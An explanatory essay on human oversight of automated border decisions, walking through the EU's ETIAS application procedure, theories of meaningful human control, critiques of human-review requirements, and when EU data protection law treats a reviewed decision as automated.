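# Meaningful human control over automated border decisions: time, authority, override and accountable procedure

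## How software takes part in a border decision

An automated border decision is a decision on a person's travel, entry, stay or detention that software makes, recommends or substantially shapes. The term covers a visa application that a program sorts before any official opens it, an online travel permit, a face scan at an airport gate, and a computer-generated recommendation to detain someone. Authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States use software for some of these decisions, and they usually promise that a human official makes the final decision.

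Meaningful human control usually means that a person can understand the outcome, change it and answer for it. An official who only confirms whatever appears on the screen does not have it. How much control an official has depends on their time and rank, and also on what the software did before the case reached them. That varies a great deal because border software has several different functions.

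### Five functions

Biometric matching compares a traveller's face or fingerprints with a stored copy. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), which registers the border crossings of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, depends on it. Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, says the system requires facial scans and fingerprints from non-EU nationals. The software typically converts an image into a list of numbers, compares it with the stored list, and reports a match when the two are close enough to pass a threshold. A looser threshold lets more impostors through but holds up fewer genuine travellers, so even the finding "this is the passport's owner" depends on a policy choice that the officer at the desk did not make. Not every border runs the full checks yet, and nine Schengen countries are allowed to delay them, as Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen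 countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

A database check looks for a person or a document in existing records. The planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will do this on a large scale, screening visitors who need no visa for the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine border checks between them. Its founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), requires the system to compare every application with police, border, visa and asylum databases, including the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds shared alerts on people and documents. A match between an application and a record is called a "hit". *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152* (2021), which amended the ETIAS law, allows a hit where only some of the data correspond, and only partially, and leaves the European Commission to specify the conditions. Two people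 can share a surname and a birth date, so some hits will point to the wrong person. That person is a false positive, someone the software flags who does not have the property it is looking for.

Risk profiling uses general traits to infer that a person belongs to a group that has caused trouble before, so it needs no record of that person. *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, a chapter of the same regulation, defines the ETIAS screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU border agency Frontex, writes the risk indicators. The unit may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. It may not base an indicator on sex or age alone, and it may never use information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or disability, among other traits.

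The permitted list can conflict with the forbidden list, because nationality and city of residence can reveal ethnic origin. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports that the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, an independent advisory body, has given both as examples of prohibited indicators. The board illustrated this with an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American. If the board is right, much of the permitted list is unusable in practice.

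The process for setting the indicators is also circular, because the Commission defines the underlying risks partly from ETIAS's own refusal rates for particular groups. A group that the rules flag often will get more examinations, which will tend to produce more refusals, and these then count as evidence about the group. The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months, but this helps only if someone checks for that feedback loop.

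Triage sorts cases into tracks that receive more or less scrutiny. Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, aptly applies the word to ETIAS as a whole, since some applications get immediate approval, some a short identity check and some a full examination. Triage does not itself refuse anyone, but it determines who is examined closely and who is not. Decisions about whom to treat as suspect also affect staff workload. The European Union's regulation provides for a tool that lets Europol, the EU police agency, and the member states estimate how a new entry on the ETIAS watchlist would change the share of applications that need manual work.

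Software also does plain arithmetic. A visitor may spend at most 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, and the EES supplies data to a web service that shows travellers how much of their stay remains. Under the European Union's article on notices, *Notification on the issue or refusal of a travel authorisation* (2020), approved ETIAS applicants will get a link to this service. For any given day, the calculation counts the days of presence in the 180-day window that ends on that day. Someone who stays from 1 March to 29 April uses 60 days. If she comes back on 1 July, all 60 still fall inside the window, so she can stay through 30 July. On 31 July the count reaches 91 and she has overstayed. The calculation involves no judgement or probability, but the result can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, for instance if the system never recorded her exit in April.

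Real systems connect these functions, so an error in one can affect the others. The missing exit record makes the traveller an overstayer in the EES. ETIAS checks for past overstays, so her next application produces a hit and goes into the slow track. Her recorded overstay also enters the statistics the Commission uses to identify risks for people like her. The officer who opens her file sees a hit from an official database and nothing to suggest that it began with a faulty record at an airport.

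### Where a human can stand

An official can be required to act before anything happens to the traveller. An official can also monitor the results while the software decides, and step in when something looks wrong. In a third arrangement, the official gets involved only after the decision has taken effect, when somebody complains or new facts turn up. "Reviewer" is the general term for an official who examines the software's output, whether before or after it takes effect.

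Having a person review each case before it proceeds looks like the strongest form of control, but it takes the most staff time. Monitoring the system takes less time per case, but the monitor mostly sees totals and samples. In ETIAS, the Central Unit and the Guidance Board do this kind of monitoring. The Central Unit must regularly audit how the system processes applications and applies the screening rules. The Guidance Board assesses the effect on applicants' rights, has access to the audits and publishes an annual report. Its members come from Frontex's fundamental rights office and consultative forum, the two EU data-protection bodies and the EU's fundamental rights agency.

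The Guidance Board can only recommend changes based on its findings. Its recommendations go to the ETIAS Screening Board, a second advisory body made up of representatives of the member states, Frontex and Europol. Article 10 of the European Union's regulation gives the Guidance Board no power to suspend a screening rule or reopen a case. The Central Unit writes the screening indicators and is also the office that can revise or delete them, after consulting the Screening Board.

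Appeal bodies usually review decisions after they are made, but this kind of review can overturn approvals as well as refusals. A National Unit, the office that each member state designates to examine ETIAS applications, can annul or revoke an authorisation that the system has already issued.

The people who choose a matching threshold or write a risk indicator also exercise control, arguably more than anyone who handles cases. Their choices affect how every later applicant is assessed, though they never see those applicants.

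### One ETIAS application, from form to appeal

Suppose a nurse from Leeds wants to spend two weeks in Portugal once ETIAS is running. She fills in an online form and pays a fee of €20, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. She gives her identity and passport details, education and occupation, and states whether she has been convicted of a terrorist offence in the previous 25 years or another listed offence in the previous 15. Under Article 19 of the EU's ETIAS regulation, the system checks that she has completed every field and paid, then creates an application file without an official reading the form.

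The system then runs the automatic checks in Article 20. Since the 2021 amendments, the list of database queries has had fifteen points. For example, the system looks for a report that her passport is lost or stolen, an alert refusing her entry, a European arrest warrant, an earlier ETIAS refusal, a past overstay, a refused visa, or an entry in Eurodac, the fingerprint database for asylum. It compares her file with the screening rules and with the ETIAS watchlist, to which Europol and the member states contribute. It also picks out any "yes" to the background questions.

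If the checks find nothing, the system issues the authorisation under Article 21 and notifies her by email. No official has looked at the case, and none will unless something changes. Her authorisation does not guarantee entry, and the border guard in Lisbon can still ask for documents and turn her away.

Suppose that a woman with the same name and birth date is the subject of an SIS alert refusing entry. The nurse's application produces a hit, and the system sends the file to the Central Unit, which works around the clock. Its staff compare the two sets of data to decide whether the nurse is the woman in the alert. Under Article 22, they have at most 12 hours from receipt of the file. If the data don't match and there is no other hit, they delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation automatically. If the data match, or doubt about her identity remains, the file goes to a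 National Unit for manual processing.

This first human check only establishes whether the applicant's data match whatever triggered the hit. That makes good sense for a name match, but there seem to be far fewer errors to catch when the hit is on a risk indicator. If an indicator covers nurses of a certain age from a certain city, and the applicant fits that description, the data match and the file moves on. Some hits skip the check. An applicant who answers "yes" to a background question, with no other hit, goes directly to a National Unit. Under the European Union's 2021 amendments, a watchlist hit always leads to manual processing, and the amended list of hits that Central Unit staff may see omits watchlist hits.

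The same amendments require the system to log each operation in the verification, with the staff member, the outcome and the justification. The Central Unit must also report periodically on false hits from the database queries, but no equivalent duty applies to the screening rules, where the figure would be most useful.

Which National Unit gets the file depends on who supplied the data behind the hit. If Austria entered the alert, an Austrian officer decides, even though the nurse was heading for Lisbon. If no member state supplied the data, as with a risk indicator, the file goes to the country where the applicant intends to stay first. The officer can see the application file and the hits, and has read-only access to several of the underlying EU databases.

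Under Article 26 of the European Union's regulation, the officer must refuse if the hit is an SIS alert refusing entry, or an SIS report that the passport is lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated. For most other database hits, for watchlist hits and for "yes" answers, the officer assesses the risk and decides whether to refuse. When a hit comes from a risk indicator, the National Unit must assess the risks individually in all cases and may "in no circumstances" take a decision automatically on the basis of that hit. The officer must record the result and the justification in the file, but Article 26 does not otherwise set out what an individual assessment consists of, so an officer who reads the file for a minute and writes a sentence might comply.

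Other authorities may also influence the decision. If another member state supplied data behind the hit, its National Unit has 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion, and the regulation treats silence as a positive opinion. If the opinion is negative, the responsible unit must refuse authorisation, even if the officer who signs the refusal disagrees. It can still issue an authorisation valid only for certain countries. Europol also has 60 hours to give an opinion if its data triggered the hit, but the responsible unit can depart from a negative Europol opinion if it records why.

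If the form doesn't give the officer enough information to decide, the officer can request more from a fixed list of options, and the applicant has 10 days to supply it. As a last resort, the unit can invite the applicant to an interview, by video if the nearest consulate is more than 500 km away. Missing the deadline or the interview is a ground for refusal. If a consulted state or Europol misses its deadline, however, it is treated as having given a positive opinion. The responsible unit has no default outcome to rely on, and Article 32 requires it to issue or refuse the authorisation by its own deadline.

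A decision is generally due within 96 hours of the submission of an admissible application. If the Central Unit uses its full 12 hours and a consulted state its full 60, the responsible officer has about 24 hours left after the last opinion arrives. If more information is requested, the decision is due within 96 hours of the reply, or within 48 hours of an interview. The longest route takes 29 days: four days to the request, ten for the reply, three for the invitation, ten until the interview and two for the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1028* (2021) provides for software that always displays the time remaining for each stage, so officers will see these limits as they work.

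Article 37 of the European Union's regulation lists the grounds for refusing an application, which include a security risk, an illegal immigration risk, a high epidemic risk, and serious doubts about the truth of the application. These grounds are broad; the definition of a security risk, for example, includes threats to public policy, internal security or the international relations of any member state. A refused applicant receives a notice that names the ground and the National Unit that refused her, and explains how to appeal. Any appeal takes place in the country that made the decision, under that country's law, so the nurse could have to appeal in Austria over a holiday in Portugal. Since 2021, applicants have had a right of access to the information in their file during the appeal, subject to data-protection rules.

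She can also apply again. An earlier refusal must not automatically lead to a new one, but it is one of the fifteen things the system searches for, so her next application will produce a hit and again go to a person for review.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

The procedure deliberately allows approvals, but not refusals, to be fully automatic. There is a sensible case for this design, which puts human time where an error does most harm to the applicant. After a wrong approval, the border guard can still refuse entry and a National Unit can revoke the authorisation. A wrong refusal keeps the applicant at home, and she has to start proceedings abroad to undo it.

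Nobody examines the automatic approvals as they happen. If the system fails to flag someone it should have flagged, the procedure gives no official a chance to notice before that person travels. The share of applicants who will be approved automatically is still unknown, because ETIAS has never run. The Central Unit will have to publish annual figures for automatic approvals, for applications that it verified, and for manual cases in each member state.

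"A refusal cannot be automatic" also guarantees less than it seems to. If the hit is an SIS refusal alert and the identity match stands, the officer must refuse. The same goes for a negative opinion from another state, apart from the option of limited territorial validity. A person issues the refusal, but whoever entered the alert or wrote the opinion made the judgement behind it, perhaps years earlier and in another country. The nurse's best protection against the wrong alert is the identity check, which the Central Unit has half a day to complete.

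The officer has the most freedom when the hit is on a risk indicator. But the file then shows only that the applicant belongs to a statistical group and contains no allegation about her. The officer has to find individual reasons for or against her because the system has supplied none.

### Where ETIAS stands

ETIAS had no announced launch date as of 17 October 2026 (Rowland, 2026, *ETIAS*). At the end of 2025, the plan was to launch it in autumn 2026 (Riehle, 2025, *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*), but in August 2026 the EU postponed it indefinitely. Corry (2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*) blamed technical failures in the EES and expected the board of eu-LISA, the EU agency responsible for building ETIAS, to discuss a revised plan in September. By mid-October, the EU had removed all specific dates from its portal and a start before 2027 looked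 unlikely (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*).

The EU wants the EES to be completely stable before ETIAS starts, partly to avoid queues, but also because ETIAS will depend on it. ETIAS will draw on EES records of overstays and refused entries, and is supposed to share hardware and software with the EES where technically possible.

Legal preparation is also late. Statewatch reports that Frontex saw a growing risk of having no data protection impact assessment, the formal analysis of how the system's use of data could affect people. Frontex's assessment appears in a document published in March 2026 and covering April to September 2025. Guidelines and privacy notices were also missing. Frontex partly blamed the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. In November 2025, however, the European Data Protection Supervisor announced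 a note from the Guidance Board on effective remedies. Riehle summarises the note as covering clear reasons, access to files, and transparency where a decision relies on algorithmic profiling.

A court case could force larger changes. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, has challenged Belgium's implementation of ETIAS, and in April 2026 Statewatch described the case as pending before the Court of Justice of the EU. The question is whether Belgium's broad notion of a security risk respects purpose limitation, the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Belgium's definition closely follows the one in the ETIAS regulation, so a ruling against it would be hard to confine to Belgium.

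How far ETIAS will use artificial intelligence is also unsettled. The screening rules described in the regulation do not require it, since comparing an applicant's age range, city and job with a list is simple matching. But eu-LISA has announced that ETIAS may use AI, and the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula told Statewatch's readers that "all options are open". Statewatch also cites an eu-LISA report according to which AI tools alone could process a decision that marks someone as a risk. This would be compatible with Article 26 if it means flagging the person for an officer, but not if it means issuing the refusal itself.

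In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on a related system, the screening of passenger name records, the booking data that airlines pass to authorities. Statewatch reads the judgment as ruling out AI for identifying risk criteria, because people cannot effectively contest a result if they cannot find out how the criteria work. The EU's AI Act may not provide safeguards soon, since it gives large EU information systems in operation before August 2027 until at least the end of 2030 to comply.

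## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons systems would always operate under human control. The ministry's own doctrine was less firm. It described going from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this could be legal. In April, *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm from weapons, called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

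Someone always sets at least a few parameters of a weapon's mission, so requiring "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Article 36 therefore added "meaningful" and listed some minimum requirements. The operator needs to know about the target area, the likely effects of the attack and why the system suggested the target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Control also has to cover each attack, because if a single authorisation covers a whole series, nobody considers the later ones. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

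The term "meaningful human control" spread quickly and became less precise. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that the phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of it. UN talks on autonomous weapons took up the idea in 2014, but Liu and Xu (2025) point out in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

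Border authorities can exploit the same ambiguity. A ministry can truthfully say that humans control its screening system, because officials wrote the rules, even if nobody controls what happens to a particular applicant. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that Australian and British officials have given assurances that a human remains involved in immigration decisions, but such assurances leave open what that person controls.

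### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply the missing theory. It builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces fails the first test if they see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but cannot do it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the process behind their action may respond to reasons but is not their own. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's mind. The paper extends their idea by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapts both tests to the people and the machine together.

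Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A good record is not enough, because tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

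Their second condition is tracing. At least one person who helped design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the one operating the system. We blame a drunk driver for a crash because he chose to drink earlier, even if he could no longer drive properly when it happened. Responsibility for a system's output can similarly lie with a designer or a manager.

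Suppose the nurse from Leeds gets a hit because an ETIAS risk indicator covers her age group, occupation and city. A good reason to refuse her would be that she herself is likely to overstay or do harm. The indicator does not track that reason, because even a very reliable traveller of the same age group, occupation and city would get the same hit. But the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the officer. The arrangement may still track the right reasons if the officer would approve her on good individual evidence and refuse her on bad, but not if every file with this hit ends in refusal regardless of what else is in it. To test this, one can hold the hit fixed, change the facts that ought to matter, and see whether the decision changes.

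Tracing can fail here even though an officer signs every refusal. The Central Unit staff who write the indicator can find out what data it uses and how often it is wrong, but the refusal notice names the National Unit. The officer there knows that she is responsible for the decision but may not know how well the indicator works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it and overestimate the weapon.

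Naming someone as responsible is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a welfare case in which neither condition was met. When a ration shop using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, denied someone food, the system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

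The theory leaves open whose reasons count, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to protect individuals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may track the reasons of legislators or designers instead of the operator's, and that it can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. Chatham House cites research on the risk assessment tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in detention decisions. Under several administrations, officials adjusted the tool's variables and weightings to suit current policy, until it effectively could not recommend release. The tool closely tracked those officials' reasons, but it would be odd to say that the officer handling the case was in control. For border decisions, it seems necessary to add the requirement that the relevant reasons include facts about the person concerned.

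Kozlovski argues that the relevant considerations, properly weighed, sometimes favour no single option. Two careful officers could then reach different decisions on the same file with little evidence without either being at fault, so disagreement between reviewers does not necessarily mean that control has failed.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, examines the problem in terms of legal liability. He uses "quasi-automation" to describe the inclusion of humans as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated process. One of his three cases is the border search. Police software combines passenger name records with other data, such as purchased social media data, to estimate the probability that a passenger belongs to some criminal group. Officers choose the probability threshold for checking someone and can, in theory, ignore any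 lead.

Wagner thinks that in practice officers can't disregard the software's leads. They have only seconds for each traveller. The police also use the searches to calibrate the software, so a search is useful to them even when it finds nothing, and an officer who skips one undermines the calibration. Yet the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the developers are not. This explanation is plausible, but Wagner's evidence that officers follow the leads comes from conversations with people who know the field, and he has no count of the leads they dropped. He also mentions that some officers can adjust the algorithm in light of its results, which gives them real control but helps only later passengers.

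He proposes seven signs that a process is quasi-automated:

1. The official has little time for the task.
2. The official lacks the qualifications for it.
3. The official carries a lot of legal liability if the system fails.
4. The official gets little support, including psychological support, for demanding work.
5. The official has to adapt to the system more than the system serves the official.
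6. The official cannot see all the relevant information.
7. The official lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever uses it.

The third sign is heavy liability, which Wagner takes as evidence that the organisation wants someone to blame. He argues that people's liability should depend on how much real agency they have. He points to the EU's aviation rules, which call for a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training but does not tolerate gross negligence.

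The seventh sign is less reliable, because an officer who rarely disagrees with the software may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the software may rarely be wrong. Wagner also sets no thresholds, so his list can show that one visa office is closer to quasi-automation than another, but not at what point quasi-automation begins.

### Four conditions and five requirements

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold.

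Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide this, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The person can know enough while still being unsure about a lot. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion or a very monotonous job can prevent this. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

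In their account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. They add the fourth because responsibility alone is not enough. A prejudiced officer who understands the system, has full power over the case and refuses people because of their ethnicity is entirely responsible for those refusals but useless as a safeguard.

These conditions are abstract, but they lead fairly directly to five things that a border authority can provide.

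| Requirement | Condition it mainly serves | What happens if only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Epistemic access | The officer has the whole file and confirms the hit without reading it |
| Information | Epistemic access | The officer reads carefully but cannot tell what the hit rests on |
| Authority | Causal power | The officer sees the mistake, but a rule or a manager forbids her to depart from the output |
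| Override | Causal power | The officer has permission to disagree, but the software offers no way to do it, or the case goes ahead anyway |
| Accountable procedure | Self-control and fitting intentions | The officer could correct the case, but her targets reward speed and nobody will ask about errors |

An officer who completely lacks one of these conditions cannot exercise effective oversight, however well the others are met. Ten hours with a file do not help an officer who has no power to change the result. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a partial shortage may still leave partial control.

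Several of these failures have occurred in public administration. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the profiling of job seekers in Poland between 2014 and 2019 in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Employment advisers could formally change the category that an algorithm gave a client, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors. When England's exam regulator standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

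According to the EDPS, staff working on Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, in theory had the power and understanding to stop a bad debt notice, but management set targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. At the border, the pressure may be political. Chatham House doubts that asylum decision-makers under such pressure, often with few resources and limited training, can serve as a control on automated functions.

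Accountability can work against the other requirements. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it. Requiring officers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system removes this incentive to agree, though it takes more time.

### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. It calls oversight meaningful when a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system as more than a formality. It calls oversight effective when that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

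The definitions overlap because both mention improvement, but the distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes the officer's role and "effective" describes the results. An inspector can check much of the role by looking at staffing, access rights and instructions, but checking the results requires comparing decisions. A visa office might give every officer an hour per file, full information and full discretion, and still find that the officers turn away more genuine visitors than the software alone would have.

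Looking at every case also does not guarantee better results than looking at some. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles humans play in running systems, argues that a person can be a required part of each decision without providing real oversight. Someone who monitors the system from outside and can actually step in may provide more. The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on the output of recommendation software, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards accordingly.

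### Green's objection

All of this assumes that people can oversee software well under the right conditions. Green (2022) rejects that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argues that laws built on it do harm.

His first premise is that governments consider an algorithm acceptable because a human oversees it. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, many of them modeled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Another 14 stress human discretion, including Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines this precisely, but they suggest that the person should be able to understand the algorithm,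 disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

The second premise is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding a person whose role is nominal. Discretion helps little if people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and most of the research Green cites on automation bias and algorithmic advice finds that they do. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. In Green's account, the conditions for "meaningful" input are not much more effective, since explanations can increase trust in bad recommendations and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

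He adds a structural reason from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An agency adopts software because the software predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Checking them is harder than the job the staff had before.

Green's third premise is that the requirement reassures people anyway. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court worried about the score's accuracy, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries remain.

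The requirement also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After a false face match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that requiring human oversight legitimises flawed systems, because it reduces scrutiny of them without reliably reducing the harm they cause. If the objection to a system is that it violates rights, he thinks even perfect reviewers would legitimise it. Reviewers who caught every error would only make it harder to argue for abolishing the system.

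The argument depends mostly on the premise about human ability, and the evidence for that premise comes largely from courts, policing and laboratories. This evidence shows that people usually did badly under the conditions studied, which is a weaker claim than that they cannot do well. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

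Bainbridge's point fits face matching, where the software may well outperform the officer who has to check it. It fits risk indicators less well, since authorities want them mainly because officers can't read every application, and an officer who interviews the nurse can learn things the indicator didn't use. Green gives telling examples of legitimation but doesn't measure how often a government would have dropped a system if it couldn't promise human review.

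### Proof before use

Green does not want to remove the humans. He wants the agency to justify the system, and the oversight it proposes, before using either.

The agency would first have to show in writing that the use is acceptable, because he thinks governments should ban some applications. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software can do most of the work. Counting a visitor's 90 days is a fair example, provided the entry and exit records are right. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. An untested risk indicator for visa refusals seems to belong here. In the mixed cases, humans decide alone unless trials show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

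The trials would start with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to the officials who will use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor them after launch. None of the policies in Green's survey required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A border agency would probably resist, arguing that publishing its risk indicators would help people evade them. It could still publish how often its officers caught planted errors in a trial.

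### Can better design answer the objection?

Sterz and colleagues accept that the research is mixed but are more hopeful about it. They cite studies in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and others that identify what helped them. In one promising design, the software proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed probability that the right one is among them. A human chooses when the set contains several answers, and the software decides when it contains only one. On certain tasks, people choosing from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

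Others want to change the conditions in which reviewers work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job to be designed, and studies how the user interface can help meet the four conditions. The EDPS reports a proposal by the scholar Johann Laux called "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Laux would rotate people through oversight roles, have several people decide together, publish test results and let those affected go to court. He admits that this would not make the systems risk-free.

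The same EDPS publication describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system built to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Better design will therefore not do much for applicants if the managers of the office handling their cases want refusals.

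The two camps agree on more than it first appears. Green agrees that some designs help, such as asking officials for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The EDPS agrees that human oversight cannot repair an inherently flawed system, and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. They still disagree mostly about the burden of proof. Green would presume that oversight fails until the agency shows that it works. This seems the right default for refusals at the border, where applicants suffer from the mistakes the agency makes while it learns.

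That proof will be harder to get for risk decisions than for face matching, where somebody can establish who the traveller really is. An authority can count the visitors it admitted who then overstayed, but it never finds out what the people it refused would have done.

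## When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

EU data protection law has special rules for decisions "based solely on automated processing". A border authority that makes such decisions needs a specific legal basis and has to offer safeguards. These rules do not apply if a person had a real part in the decision, though the authority must still process data lawfully and accurately. The law does not make the authority prove that its reviewers catch errors. Whether the special rules apply depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

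### Article 22 and its counterparts

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. An authority can therefore break it even if the traveller never complains.

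Article 22 permits a fully automated decision only when a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or an EU or national law authorises it. Border authorities will nearly always need an authorising law, because a visa applicant has no contract with the consulate and someone who needs permission to travel can hardly refuse consent freely. Article 22 specifies minimum safeguards only for contracts and consent, but the CJEU held that an authorising law must provide them too. These safeguards include human intervention, an opportunity for the person to express their view, and a way to challenge the decision. A state that legalises fully automated visa refusals must therefore still keep officials available to reconsider them.

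Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets a similar rule for the police. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), the GDPR generally governs automated decisions in migration and asylum, but the directive applies where authorities use automation for law enforcement, and it gives people weaker rights to information. Article 11 covers decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects. Only a law can authorise them, and that law must at least guarantee human intervention. Article 24 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 covers EU bodies such as Frontex and closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR.

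One ETIAS application can fall under three sets of data protection rules. The Central Unit follows the rules for EU bodies. A National Unit follows the police directive when it examines data to prevent terrorism or serious crime, and the GDPR when it issues or refuses the authorisation. Automatic approvals are also solely automated decisions, but they are lawful because the ETIAS regulation authorises them.

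### Authority and competence to change the result

The GDPR does not define "solely". The usual test comes from guidelines that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted jointly in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise organisations to record, in their data protection impact assessment, how far humans are involved and at what stage.

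By this test, the Central Unit's identity check does not count as human involvement in a later refusal, because its staff have no say on whether the applicant is a risk. The National Unit officer does have a say, but it is unclear whether the power to disagree is enough or whether she must sometimes use it. The guidelines give an example of a solely automated decision, in which someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. This suggests examining an office's decisions over many cases, since a signature on one file is very little evidence of influence. But the guidelines set no minimum time per file and no minimum rate of disagreement, so an authority has plenty of room to argue that its review counts as human involvement.

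Palmiotto mainly objects that most public-sector software never reaches the threshold, because it assists officials and does not replace them. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised them accordingly. When two campaigning organisations took the Home Office to court, it replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on that defence.

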